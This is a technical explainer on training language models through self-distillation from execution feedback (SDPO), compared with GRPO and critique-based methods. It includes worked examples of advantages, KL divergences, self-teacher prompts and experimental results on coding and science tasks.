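# Self-distillation from execution feedback and successful attempts, compared with critique-based training

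## Training a language model on tasks a program can check

Self-distillation from execution feedback is a method for training a language model on its own mistakes. The model attempts a task, typically a programming problem. A program runs the attempt and returns text such as an error message or a failed test with its input. The training procedure adds this feedback to the model's prompt and recomputes the probability of each piece of the failed attempt. If the feedback makes a piece less probable, training lowers that piece's probability for the model without the feedback too. Critique-based methods start from the same failures, but the model writes a new answer with the help of a critique and is then trained on that answer. Both approaches grew out of a simpler procedure that uses only whether the attempt passed or failed.

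A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a small unit of text, such as a word, part of a word, or a bracket. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the tokens already produced, then samples one. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that turns a situation into probabilities for the next move, so a language model in training is a policy. An attempt, often called a "rollout" in the literature, is one complete answer sampled from the model. Training changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine the probabilities, so that better tokens become more likely.

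For some tasks, a program can check a language model's attempts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists unit tests for code, algebra software and proof checkers for mathematics, and database lookups for factual questions. The program returns a reward, usually 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for an incorrect one. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It replaced the reward model used in earlier practice, a neural network that estimates how good an answer is, with a fixed verification function. This removes the reward model's errors, but the checker can still be wrong. For example, incorrect code that passes weak tests still receives a reward of 1.

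### Scoring attempts against each other

A reward of 1 means little if every attempt at the problem earns 1, so the training rule needs a baseline. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second model of about the policy's size to estimate one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has become the standard method for RLVR. GRPO samples several attempts at the same problem, called a group, and uses their average reward as the baseline. The distance from that baseline is the advantage, the number that sets how strongly training raises or lowers a token's probability. In its simplest form:

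advantage of an attempt = its reward − mean reward of its group

If two attempts in a group of eight pass, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Each success has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each failure has an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. GRPO assigns each attempt's advantage to every token in it. The advantages of the eight attempts sum to zero, since 2 × 0.75 = 6 × 0.25. If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every token gets an advantage of 0.

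The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. In the example, this is about 0.43, so the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) dropped this division and another by answer length as sources of bias. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, when rewards are only right or wrong, dividing by the standard deviation gives very easy and very hard problems more weight relative to problems of medium difficulty. A group whose attempts all got the same reward produces no update under either version.

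### What a pass-or-fail score leaves out

Suppose a failed program has one wrong line out of eighty. Every token gets −0.25, including those in the correct lines. In a passing attempt, every token gets +0.75, even those in a mistake that happened to do no harm. This is called the credit assignment problem, and it arises because there is only one reward, given at the end, which doesn't identify the tokens responsible for the result.

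Bay and Yearick show that GRPO's update on a problem points from the average failed attempt towards the average successful one. Whatever the two have in common therefore tends to cancel, which helps isolate the error. But this comparison is statistical and needs many samples to separate one bad line from incidental differences in how each program was written. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, which required another model to do the scoring.

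The other shortfall appears on hard problems, where the policy learns nothing from a group of eight attempts if all of them fail. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts will all succeed or all fail with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem it solves 5% of the time, eight attempts all fail about 66% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with solve rates recorded from 64 attempts at each by Llama-3.1-8B. They estimated that 44% of the problems would yield no update at a group size of eight, and 17% at a group size of 64. These are estimates for one fixed model rather than counts from a training run, and the share will shift as a policy improves.

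Part of that loss is harmless, because Llama solved 7.2% of the problems in every recorded attempt and there is little left to learn from those. It never solved another 4.0%, which are the problems a trainer would most like to use. A GRPO variant called DAPO discards groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail, and samples others to replace them. This keeps the training batch full of usable comparisons, but the policy still learns nothing from problems it cannot solve.

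Yet running a failed program usually produces more than a zero. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, built a coding environment modelled on the practice site LeetCode. One of its messages begins:

```
ZeroDivisionError: division by zero
Line 73 in separateSquares (Solution.py)
```

The input on which the program crashed appears below this. If a program runs but gives the wrong answer, the environment returns the input, the output and the expected output. In one case, the program returned 6 but the test required 22.875. All such text is execution feedback. Outcome-only training replaces each of these messages with a score of 0, discarding details such as the line number in one message and the right answer to a test in another.

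Language models can already use this text when it is in the prompt. This is called in-context learning, where the prompt changes the model's predictions but not its weights. Given the error message, a capable model can often find the likely fault and propose a fix. Coding agents depend on this ability. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a patch, runs the tests and uses the error messages to revise the patch. But the model starts the next task with the same weights. The remaining problem is to change the weights so that the model keeps the benefit of the message when it is no longer in the prompt.

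### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Distillation is an established way to transfer behaviour from one model to another. A student model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a teacher, which is usually larger. The target at each position is a full set of probabilities, so the student gets information about plausible alternatives as well as the preferred token. Researchers call this signal dense because a 500-token answer supplies 500 such targets, whereas RLVR supplies one number for the whole answer.

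In classical distillation, the student trains on text from a dataset or from the teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) illustrates the weakness of this approach with a student solving a mathematics problem. Once the student makes a wrong step, the teacher's solution no longer shows how to continue, because it never included that step. According to imitation learning theory, if the student has a small error rate on the teacher's text, its total error when working from its own text can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the answer's length.

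In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempt and the teacher supplies probabilities at every position in it, including where the student goes wrong. "On-policy" means that the text comes from the policy being trained. MiniLLM and GKD, both from 2024, brought the idea to language models. One risk is that even a capable teacher can give misleading probabilities when an attempt starts badly enough.

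Matching two sets of probabilities requires a measure of how far apart they are. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i) · log( p(i) / q(i) )

The sum runs over the possible tokens. The result is zero when p and q agree, and it depends on which of them comes first. Forward KL puts the teacher first, reverse KL the student. Suppose that only two tokens are possible at some position in a program, `<` and `<=`. With natural logarithms, two cases show the difference:

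| Teacher (`<`, `<=`) | Student (`<`, `<=`) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.99, 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

In the first row, the student gives a probability of only 0.01 to a token that the teacher gives 0.50. Forward KL penalises this heavily, because the term 0.5 × log(0.50/0.01) alone contributes 1.96. In the second row, the student gives half its probability to a token that the teacher gives almost none, and reverse KL is the larger of the two. The choice matters most when the student cannot copy the teacher exactly. Forward KL then favours a student that covers all the teacher's options, at the risk of putting probability on poor compromises between them. Reverse KL favours a student that settles on a single good option. On-policy distillation typically uses reverse KL, according to *A Brief Overview* (Cui, Li and Li,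 2026).

All this assumes that a stronger teacher exists. Often none does, especially when the goal is to train a model that outperforms the best ones available. Running a teacher also takes memory and computing time. Song and Zheng also cite scaling studies in which improving the teacher past some point made the student worse.

### Models that learn from their own output

Several earlier methods did not need a stronger model. Expert iteration, from 2017, combines a policy with a search procedure such as tree search. The combination plays better than the policy alone, so the policy trains to imitate it, and the cycle repeats.

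*STaR* (2022) introduced the Self-Taught Reasoner, which applies the idea to written reasoning. The model writes step-by-step solutions, and the procedure keeps those that reach the right answer. For the problems it got wrong, the model receives the correct answer and writes reasoning that leads to it. Each round ends with fine-tuning on both sets. The method works only if the model already does better than chance, and GPT-2 could not improve this way even on arithmetic. The method also keeps bad reasoning when guesses are often right, as with yes-or-no questions.

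Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, used one model as both teacher and student. The two started with identical weights and differed only in their prompts. In one experiment, the teacher's prompt contained a task description with worked examples, while the student's contained only the input. Across ten language tasks, the student's score on Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer, rose from 9.0 to 34.7. The teacher scored 43.4, so training moved about three quarters of the prompt's benefit into the weights. The student learned from text the teacher generated, so its own mistakes were never reviewed.

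A year later, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) introduced the forerunner of the rewriting methods in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. They paid annotators to describe the most important flaw in each model-written summary. A language model then wrote five revisions, a model picked the one that best incorporated the feedback, and the researchers used it as the fine-tuning target. With up to 5,000 examples, this matched or beat fine-tuning on human-written summaries.

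The critique-based method depended on a model that could already act on feedback. Scheurer and colleagues tested this ability separately by asking GPT-3 models to delete particular words from a sentence. The 175-billion-parameter model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model only 8.2%. The method trained the model only on the improved summaries, without the feedback, so nothing in the training data connected an improvement to the flaw it fixed.

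On-policy self-distillation combines on-policy distillation with the shared weights used by Snell and colleagues. The student attempts the problem from the problem statement alone. The same model, with extra material in its prompt, then acts as self-teacher and supplies new probabilities for each position of that attempt. The extra material is called privileged information because the model will not have it in ordinary use. In SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), the method of Hübotter and colleagues, it consists of execution feedback and the model's own successful attempts. The self-teacher generates no new text, so the added computation is one more pass over the student's attempt.

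In critique-based training, such as Critique-GRPO (2025) and GOLF (2026), the model receives a critique or a collection of earlier failures and writes a new attempt, called a refinement, which is added to the reinforcement learning data. This requires more generation, but it produces a complete answer that the checker can score, possibly one that the policy would almost never have reached from the problem statement alone. Re-scoring instead corrects the failed attempt position by position, including positions after the attempt has already gone wrong.

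## What the teacher is shown: test output and successful attempts

Anything useful that SDPO's self-teacher can add comes from its prompt. A training step starts as follows:

1. Sample a group of attempts at each problem. In their coding experiments, Hübotter and colleagues used 32 problems per step and eight attempts at each, or 256 attempts in all.
2. Run every attempt, and keep its reward along with any text the environment returns.
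3. Build a self-teacher prompt for each attempt from the problem, the test output and any success in the group.
4. Place the student's attempt after that prompt and compute how likely the model now finds each of its tokens.

The self-teacher's prompt has this layout, where square brackets mark the parts that vary:

```
[problem]

Correct solution:
[a successful attempt from the group]

The following is feedback from your unsuccessful earlier attempt:
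[output of this attempt]

Correctly solve the original question.
```

The two middle parts are optional. The "correct solution" is always one of the model's own attempts, not a reference answer from a dataset. The attempt under review comes after the prompt, where the model's answer would go, so the self-teacher predicts the attempt's tenth token from the prompt and the first nine tokens. Hübotter and colleagues found that small changes to the template's wording made little difference.

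### What each attempt's prompt contains

If an attempt fails but another in its group succeeds, the self-teacher's prompt contains the successful attempt and omits the error output. For example, if both programs read the input in the same way but the failed one sorts it in the wrong order, the self-teacher should lower the probabilities mainly at the sort, where the programs differ. If the successful program uses a different algorithm, the self-teacher may also assign low probabilities to the failed attempt's opening lines, even though they could have led to a correct program.

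The choice of successful attempt in the prompt also matters. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation research, warn that random choice usually selects a common type of solution, which training then makes even more common. A related method, *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026), also includes failed attempts from the group as mistakes to avoid.

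If the whole group fails, the prompt contains only the output of the attempt under review. Hübotter and colleagues illustrate how a model can use feedback without a solution, with a toy example on Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The problem asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes:

```
def numbers_up_to_n(n):
    return list(range(1, n + 1))
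```

The feedback is "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops just before its second argument, so `range(1, n)` would exclude n. The self-teacher's probabilities stay close to the student's at most positions but change where the code sets the end of the range, even though the feedback contains no code.

Real test output is often harder to use than an instruction like "Don't include n". A failed test may report only the wrong output and the expected one, and the self-teacher has to trace that mismatch to a line of code without writing out any reasoning.

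The paper and the released code treat passing attempts differently. When the self-teacher evaluates a passing attempt, the paper's template gives it that same attempt as the correct solution. The self-teacher can then copy it, so almost every token should become more likely, including any harmless mistakes. Ecosyste.ms' *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation (SDPO)* (2026), which reproduces the code's documentation, lists a default setting that stops an attempt from serving as its own demonstration. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes SDPO as skipping successes by default.

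Some environments return only pass or fail. Hübotter and colleagues trained on two such tasks: answering multiple-choice science questions and turning a request into the right call to a software tool. When an attempt fails, the self-teacher's prompt can still include a successful attempt from the same group. If the whole group fails, the prompt contains only the problem and the closing instruction. The self-teacher then has no information that the student lacks, so SDPO, like GRPO, makes no progress on that group.

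The harder the problem, the less likely it is that a failed attempt has a successful one in its group. In a group of eight, each failed attempt has seven others alongside it. If the policy solves the problem half the time, the chance that at least one of those seven succeeded is 1 − 0.5^7, or 99%. At a solve rate of 5%, the chance falls to 30%. Error output therefore matters most on hard problems, where there is often no successful attempt to show the teacher.

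The version described in Hugging Face's *SDPO* documentation does not show the teacher error output by default. If a user turns this option on, the teacher is shown error output even when it is also shown a successful attempt.

### Comparing the types of feedback

Hübotter and colleagues tested the parts of the prompt separately on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest programming problems. They first had the self-teacher write new answers to see how much each kind of information helped it. They then trained a student with each version of the prompt for up to 60 steps. Before training, the student solved 27.9% of the problems.

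| Added to the prompt | Self-teacher accuracy before training | Same output as the original attempt | Student accuracy after training | Student entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test output | 32.5% | 13.7% | 39.9% | 0.40 |
| Successful attempt | 42.4% | 12.1% | 42.6% | 0.41 |
| Both | 42.5% | 10.1% | 48.3% | 0.38 |
| Both, plus the student's original attempt | 39.3% | 30.0% | 44.5% | 0.23 |

The third column shows how often the self-teacher's new answer got the same result from the environment as the student's original attempt. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens, and is zero when one token gets all of it.

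Using both test output and successful attempts raised the student's accuracy by 5.7 points over using successful attempts alone. The standard deviations were about 1.4 points, so random variation between runs is an unlikely explanation. Yet the two self-teachers had almost the same accuracy on the problems, 42.4% and 42.5%. Adding the test output must have improved the training signal in some way that the self-teacher's accuracy doesn't reflect.

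One likely reason is that test output is available even when no attempt in a group succeeds. A self-teacher that relies on successful attempts has no extra information in that case. The test output may not be enough for it to solve the problem, but it can still show part of what went wrong. If the experiment followed the template's usual rule, no prompt contained both kinds of information, so the whole gain came from covering more failures.

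A separate experiment shows that a self-teacher can be useful even when it cannot solve the problem. Hübotter and colleagues selected 19 LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen3-8B rarely solved, and trained on one problem at a time. At the first step, the self-teacher's accuracy was exactly 0% on 15 of them, but SDPO eventually solved each of the 19 in at least one run. Repeated sampling or repeated prompting with feedback also solved 18, so training was not always necessary. The remaining problem is the clearest case, because neither alternative solved it within 2,750 attempts.

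#### Why the original attempt hurts

Including the student's original attempt in the prompt lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 44.5%. The attempt identifies the program that produced the error, but the self-teacher already processes that program token by token during re-scoring. A complete copy in the prompt gives the self-teacher a text to imitate, because language models readily repeat text from earlier in their context. The self-teacher then rates wrong tokens as likely because they match the copy, which hides the disagreement that training relies on.

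The measurements fit this explanation. With the attempt in its prompt, the self-teacher reproduced the original result 30.0% of the time, up from 10.1%. The student's entropy fell from 0.38 to 0.23, and it fell most at tokens where the student had been uncertain. A student with lower entropy samples fewer alternatives, so it is less likely to find a new solution.

Hübotter and colleagues saw a similar effect without training. When they prompted a model repeatedly on hard problems, keeping only the past feedback worked much better than also keeping the past attempts. They also write that showing only successful attempts reduces variety, but the table gives little support for this, since the student's entropy was slightly higher with successful attempts alone than with both sources.

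#### How much depends on successful attempts

The model's own correct attempts can be more useful than solutions from a dataset. *Train Ahead, Distill Back* (2026) compared the two in a related form of self-distillation. Students scored 27.50 when the self-teacher was shown a correct attempt by the student, 20.83 when it was shown a reference solution, and 18.98 when it was shown only the final answer. Removing the final answer from the correct attempt lowered the score only to 25.83, so most of the benefit came from the reasoning. The model's own solution may work better because it resembles the attempt under review in style and method, so fewer of the differences between them are incidental.

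Zhang and colleagues tested how SDPO performs when the teacher sees no other successful attempts. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on FiNER, a task of labelling financial terms in company filings, and reduced the group size from eight to one. Accuracy dropped substantially. They argue that raw feedback often shows that an attempt failed without identifying the decision that caused the failure.

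Smaller groups also mean fewer attempts to learn from, so the drop does not prove that the missing successes caused it. But when the model wrote reflections on its failures and kept a list of lessons for the self-teacher, groups of one did better than ordinary SDPO with groups of eight. This suggests that the form of the feedback was a large part of the problem. On LiveCodeBench, by contrast, test output alone raised accuracy by 12 points, perhaps because the error messages there are specific enough to act on.

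### A negative result on GPU kernels

Execution feedback did not help in a small experiment on GPU kernels, programs that run on graphics processors. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, Barnes (2026) first used GRPO to train GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with about 120 billion parameters, on 80 kernel-writing tasks, then applied SDPO to five other tasks. The self-teacher's prompt contained a correct solution, if the batch had one, and a report on compilation, correctness, speed and errors. In a second version, which Barnes calls prompt-only, the self-teacher received no execution feedback.

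The score was the percentage of kernels that were both correct and faster than a reference program. Barnes ran each version with three random seeds, which fix the random choices in a run:

| Version | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With execution feedback | 35.6% | 18.8% | 24.4% | 26.3% |
| Prompt-only | 38.8% | 23.8% | 28.8% | 30.4% |

Barnes suggests that feedback is redundant when the environment provides a detailed reward, such as a continuous measure of speed. A model of this size may also already know enough about typical errors. The reward explanation seems doubtful, however, because SDPO replaces the reward with the comparison between self-teacher and student, so neither version used the speed measurement directly in its updates.

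The prompt-only version was also an unusual baseline, because a self-teacher that sees little beyond the problem has almost nothing to add to a student with the same weights. Training should therefore barely change the model. Barnes's token counts fit this reading, with the prompt-only self-teacher processing 313,000 tokens and the student 311,000. With seed 42, the model scored 37.5% before any adaptation, which is between the two results for that seed. The experiment may therefore compare a little feedback-based training with almost no training.

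Feedback did worse with all three seeds, which is stronger evidence than the difference in means because scores varied widely between seeds. But if feedback made no difference, all three comparisons would still point the same way one time in four. The scores are consistent with 160 kernels per run, so the gaps are only five, eight and seven kernels. Training was also brief, with 320 attempts per run, only slightly more than Hübotter and colleagues used in a single step.

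The result is a reason to test whether feedback helps on a new task before relying on it. It comes from only five tasks and one model, so it is weak evidence that execution feedback does harm, even for GPU kernels. Barnes leaves open whether the result would differ with smaller models, harder tasks or other feedback formats.

### Empty and misleading feedback

Hübotter and colleagues caution that a model may fail to learn if its feedback is uninformative or misleading. Uninformative feedback leaves the self-teacher's probabilities close to the student's, so the attempt is mostly wasted. Misleading feedback is more dangerous because it can move the self-teacher's probabilities in the wrong direction.

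If a faulty checker rejects every attempt in a group, GRPO makes no update. SDPO still puts the false error message in the prompt, and the self-teacher may then lower the probability of correct code. Hübotter and colleagues discarded one LiveCodeBench problem because rounding errors in the environment caused it to reject programs with correct logic.

Weak tests create the opposite problem. A wrong program that passes them is used as the "correct solution" for every failed attempt in its group. This could happen in the LiveCodeBench experiments, where training used a random half of each problem's tests. A lucky guess with faulty reasoning on a four-option science question would also be treated as a correct solution. *SIPO* (2026), which combines self-distillation with reinforcement learning, gives some indication of the harm. On chemistry questions, training levelled off at a lower reward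 when the self-teacher was given an incorrect attempt instead of a successful one.

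## Turning the teacher's probabilities into a reward for every token

Re-scoring an attempt gives SDPO two sets of probabilities at every position, one from the student and one from the self-teacher. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, adds up the differences between them:

loss = Σ KL( student's probabilities at t ‖ self-teacher's probabilities at t )

The sum runs over every position t in the attempt. The student's distribution is the first argument, so this is the reverse KL. If the feedback changes none of the model's predictions, the loss is zero and the attempt has no effect on training.

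The student and self-teacher share their weights, so training could reduce this loss in two ways. It could move the student's predictions towards the self-teacher's, or it could destroy the signal by changing the model so that feedback no longer affects its predictions. Hübotter and colleagues prevent the second with a stop-gradient, which makes the training software treat the self-teacher's probabilities as constants when it calculates each weight update. The self-teacher's weights can still change from one update to the next.

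### From the loss to an advantage

Write π(i) for the student's probability of token i and q(i) for the self-teacher's. The loss at one position is then Σ π(i) · log( π(i) / q(i) ). A change in the weights affects π(i) both in front of the logarithm and inside it. The effect inside the logarithm adds up to the total change in the student's probabilities, which is zero because they always sum to 1. Only the effect in front remains, so the logarithm acts as a fixed score for each token. With its sign reversed, this score is the advantage:

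advantage of token i = log( q(i) / π(i) )

The advantage is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely. It has the same role in the update as GRPO's advantage, so existing reinforcement learning code can run SDPO with few changes.

Take the earlier example, in which the model wrote `range(1, n + 1)` and the feedback was "Don't include n." After `n`, suppose that only three tokens are possible, with these invented probabilities:

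| Next token | Student | Self-teacher | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+` (written by the student) | 0.60 | 0.15 | log(0.15/0.60) = −1.39 |
| `)` | 0.20 | 0.70 | log(0.70/0.20) = +1.25 |
| `-` | 0.20 | 0.15 | log(0.15/0.20) = −0.29 |

If two of the eight attempts in the group passed, GRPO would give −0.25 to the `+` and to every other token in the attempt, including the correct `def` at the start. It would give `)` no score, because the student didn't write it. SDPO penalises the `+` and raises the probability of the token that would have fixed the program. Its advantages are close to zero where the feedback makes no difference.

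The effect of a token's advantage depends on how it compares with the student's probability-weighted average advantage, here −0.64. The `-` token's advantage of −0.29 is above this average. If training could adjust the three tokens independently, a small first update would therefore slightly raise the token's probability, and further updates would lower it to the self-teacher's 0.15.

The update ignores each token's influence on the rest of the attempt. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) explain in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that this follows from treating the sampled text as fixed. If a program opens with an unworkable algorithm, the update penalises its first tokens only for the mismatch at their own positions, even if they cause all the later mismatches. The missing term takes a lot of computation to estimate and varies widely between samples. Hübotter and colleagues tried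 including it and found no measurable gain.

*β-OPSD*, a variant of self-distillation for mathematics, does give tokens credit for what follows them. It raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model by 5.74 points over the plain method. But it also changed the target the student learns to match, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the gain.

### The environment does not set these rewards

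In SDPO, the environment supplies only text and a pass-or-fail result. That result determines which attempts can serve as correct solutions in the self-teacher's prompt, but it doesn't appear in the loss. The −1.39 in the example is a change in the model's own prediction, and no test has checked that `+` was the faulty token.

Hübotter and colleagues show that minimising the loss is equivalent to maximising an implicit reward, log q(i), plus an entropy bonus. The reward is therefore higher for tokens to which the self-teacher assigns higher probability. A token can be likely because it is correct or because it matches the style of the successful attempt in the prompt. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) takes its title from this gap between likelihood and value.

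GRPO's advantages are noisy, but on average they move the model towards a higher pass rate. SDPO's are less noisy but biased, because they depend on the self-teacher's judgement. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, prove that the two methods would move the model in the same direction if the teacher made every correct answer more likely by the same factor relative to the incorrect ones. A real self-teacher may not do this, and its updates can lower the reward.

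### Separating richer information from denser rewards

SDPO differs from GRPO in using richer information and in giving each token its own advantage. To separate the two, Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench with three versions of the advantage:

- **Many tokens per position:** an advantage for each of the 100 tokens that the student finds most likely.
- **One token per position:** an advantage only for the student's most likely token.
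- **One number per attempt:** the average advantage of the tokens in the attempt, applied to all of them.

Accuracy was highest with many tokens per position, followed by one token per position, then one number per attempt. All three versions beat GRPO. A single number per attempt is no denser than GRPO's reward, so that version's advantage over GRPO must come from the information in the self-teacher's prompt.

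That information helps in at least two ways. GRPO gives every failed attempt in a group the same advantage, while the averaged version can penalise an almost correct program less than a badly wrong one. The averaged version also produces an update when every attempt in the group fails, as long as the test output changes the self-teacher's predictions. The experiment doesn't show how much each benefit contributed.

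Scoring several tokens also helped in safety training. *EOPSA* (2026) applied self-distillation to this problem and compared divergences over the 512 most likely tokens with a version that used only the token the student sampled. The sampled-token version worked reasonably well but did worse than forward KL over the larger set. In the three-token example, scoring only the sampled token would show that `+` was a poor choice but not whether to replace it with `)` or `-`.

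### Keeping the most likely tokens

Comparing the full sets of probabilities takes a lot of memory. Qwen3's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, and Hübotter and colleagues allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens. At two bytes per value, the student's probabilities for one answer of that length take up about 2.5 gigabytes, and the self-teacher's take up the same amount.

SDPO avoids this by keeping only the student's probabilities for its K most likely tokens and the self-teacher's probabilities for the same tokens. It treats the remaining tokens as a single token, called the tail. With K = 100, each of the two sets of values for that answer takes less than two megabytes.

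In the example, with K = 1, SDPO would keep the `+` token and combine the other two into a tail. The student gives this tail a probability of 0.40 and the self-teacher gives it 0.85, so its advantage is log(0.85/0.40) = +0.75. Training would still move probability away from `+`, but it would no longer favour `)` over `-`. Likewise, if the right token is outside the student's top 100, training would not favour it over the many other tokens in the tail.

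A small K seems to be enough. Hübotter and colleagues list K = 100 for their science and tool-use experiments and K = 20 for their main coding runs. Thinking Machines also sets the default to 20 for a related method, SDFT, and states in its documentation page *tinker_cookbook.distillation.sdft.Config* that this matches using the full vocabulary in practice.

As a side effect, the tail changes how varied the student's outputs are. Zucchet and Linderman repeated the SDPO chemistry experiment with different values of K and found that the student's entropy rose as K fell. When they dropped the tail and rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, entropy hardly depended on K.

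### Choosing a divergence

The advantage formula above comes from reverse KL, but SDPO can use other measures of the difference between student and self-teacher. One is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set of probabilities with the average of the two, m:

JS = ½ KL( student ‖ m ) + ½ KL( self-teacher ‖ m )

With natural logarithms, this never exceeds 0.69, whereas reverse KL has no upper limit. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the self-teacher gives it 0.0001, the token's advantage is −8.5, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. When Hübotter and colleagues trained on single hard problems with reverse KL, they limited advantages to between −5 and 5.

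They used different settings for their two main groups of experiments:

| Setting | Science and tool use | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Jensen–Shannon | Reverse KL |
| Tokens compared at each position | 100 plus tail | 20 plus tail |
| Teacher update rate | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |

The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights, and the teacher update rate sets how quickly the self-teacher follows the student. For science and tool use, Hübotter and colleagues searched over forward KL and Jensen–Shannon, but not reverse KL.

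Reverse KL might well have failed there. In Zucchet and Linderman's chemistry runs, it caused the student's entropy to collapse, which lowered accuracy. Feedback already makes the self-teacher's predictions less varied than the student's, and reverse KL tends to make the student's even less varied. The effect compounds because the next self-teacher is based on that student. Each chemistry setting had only one run, but three runs per setting on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, showed a similar pattern.

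Yet reverse KL worked in the coding experiments, possibly because the learning rate was lower. On GSM8K, Zucchet and Linderman found that settings that reduced entropy more needed a lower learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00001, reverse KL left the model worse than before training, while settings closer to forward KL continued to improve up to 0.00003. The slower teacher in the coding experiments probably helped too.

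Other self-distillation methods use forward KL, including OPSD (On-Policy Self-Distillation), whose self-teacher sees a reference solution from the dataset. In *EOPSA*'s safety experiments, forward KL gave the best average results, ahead of reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon. No divergence has been best across all these tasks, and in the chemistry runs the choice changed accuracy by only a few points as long as entropy didn't collapse.

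The differences are small partly because, as Zucchet and Linderman prove, the divergences produce almost the same update when student and teacher are already close. In self-distillation, the two should be close at most positions, so the choice of divergence matters mainly where the feedback changes the prediction substantially.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters when different feedback leads to different predictions at the same point. The student sees only the problem, so it must use one set of probabilities for all feedback. Suppose the self-teacher gives `<` a probability of 0.99 with one error message and 0.50 with another, `<=` is the only alternative, and both messages are equally common. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* shows that the best student under forward KL matches the ordinary average, here 0.745. Under reverse KL, the best student matches the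 geometric average, rescaled to sum to 1, which gives `<` about 0.91. This is higher because reverse KL gives more weight to the very low probability of `<=` under the first message.

### Steadying the teacher

If the self-teacher always uses the student's latest weights, every update to the student also changes its next target. Hübotter and colleagues compared this with three steadier versions on LiveCodeBench, over 90 training steps and three runs each:

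| Self-teacher | Best accuracy | Average accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| Latest student weights | 36.1% | 29.8% |
| Frozen at the initial weights | 48.8% | 44.4% |
| Moving average of student weights | 49.3% | 45.3% |
| Trust region | 50.6% | 45.6% |

Training with the latest weights as the teacher eventually broke down. Zucchet and Linderman saw a similar failure in chemistry, where entropy collapsed without a stabilized self-teacher, even with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. *Denser ≠ Better*, which studied training on a series of tasks, found that the loop between student and self-teacher can also amplify formatting quirks.

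The self-teacher has a separate copy of the weights, kept as a moving average of the student's. At an update rate of 0.01, each update sets this copy to 99% of its old value plus 1% of the student's. The share of the initial weights halves about every 69 updates, or about every 14 at the rate of 0.05 used for science and tool use. According to *I-SDPO* (2026), a fast-moving teacher is too similar to the student to provide an independent target, while a slow one becomes outdated.

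The trust-region version combines predictions instead of weights. It computes probabilities from both the initial and the latest weights, with the feedback in the prompt each time, and then combines them:

teacher probability ∝ (initial probability)^0.99 × (latest probability)^0.01

The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to sum to 1.

Hübotter and colleagues think the last two versions beat the frozen teacher because the self-teacher improves as the student does. Its accuracy when writing its own answers also rose during training. But this explanation fits the trust-region version poorly, because that version scored highest with a self-teacher that is nearly frozen. If the latest weights make a token ten times as likely as the initial weights did, the combined probability is only about 2% higher than the initial one before rescaling.

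The leads are also small. The best accuracies have standard errors of 0.3 to 0.9 points, which makes the frozen and moving-average versions hard to tell apart. Their averages over training differ more clearly, by about one point. Robert and Qader note that OPSD freezes its teacher, and Thinking Machines found a frozen teacher about as good as a moving average for SDFT. The strong result in the table is the drop of more than 12 points from using the latest weights.

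A student can become more accurate than its frozen teacher was initially. The teacher's weights stay the same, but its prompts contain new test output and successful attempts as the student improves. The student reached 48.8% with a frozen teacher, while the initial self-teacher had scored 42.5% when it wrote answers itself.

### Combining SDPO with GRPO

Since GRPO's advantage is tied to the actual test result, adding it to SDPO's could correct some of the self-teacher's errors. Hübotter and colleagues used a weighted average:

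combined advantage = 0.9 × GRPO advantage + 0.1 × SDPO advantage

SDPO can contribute a large share of the combined advantage despite its weight of 0.1, because its advantages can be several times larger than GRPO's. In the three-token example, `+` gets 0.9 × (−0.25) + 0.1 × (−1.39) = −0.36, and more than a third of that comes from SDPO. GRPO scores only the token that the student wrote, so `)`, which the student didn't write, gets just the SDPO term, 0.1 × 1.25 = +0.13.

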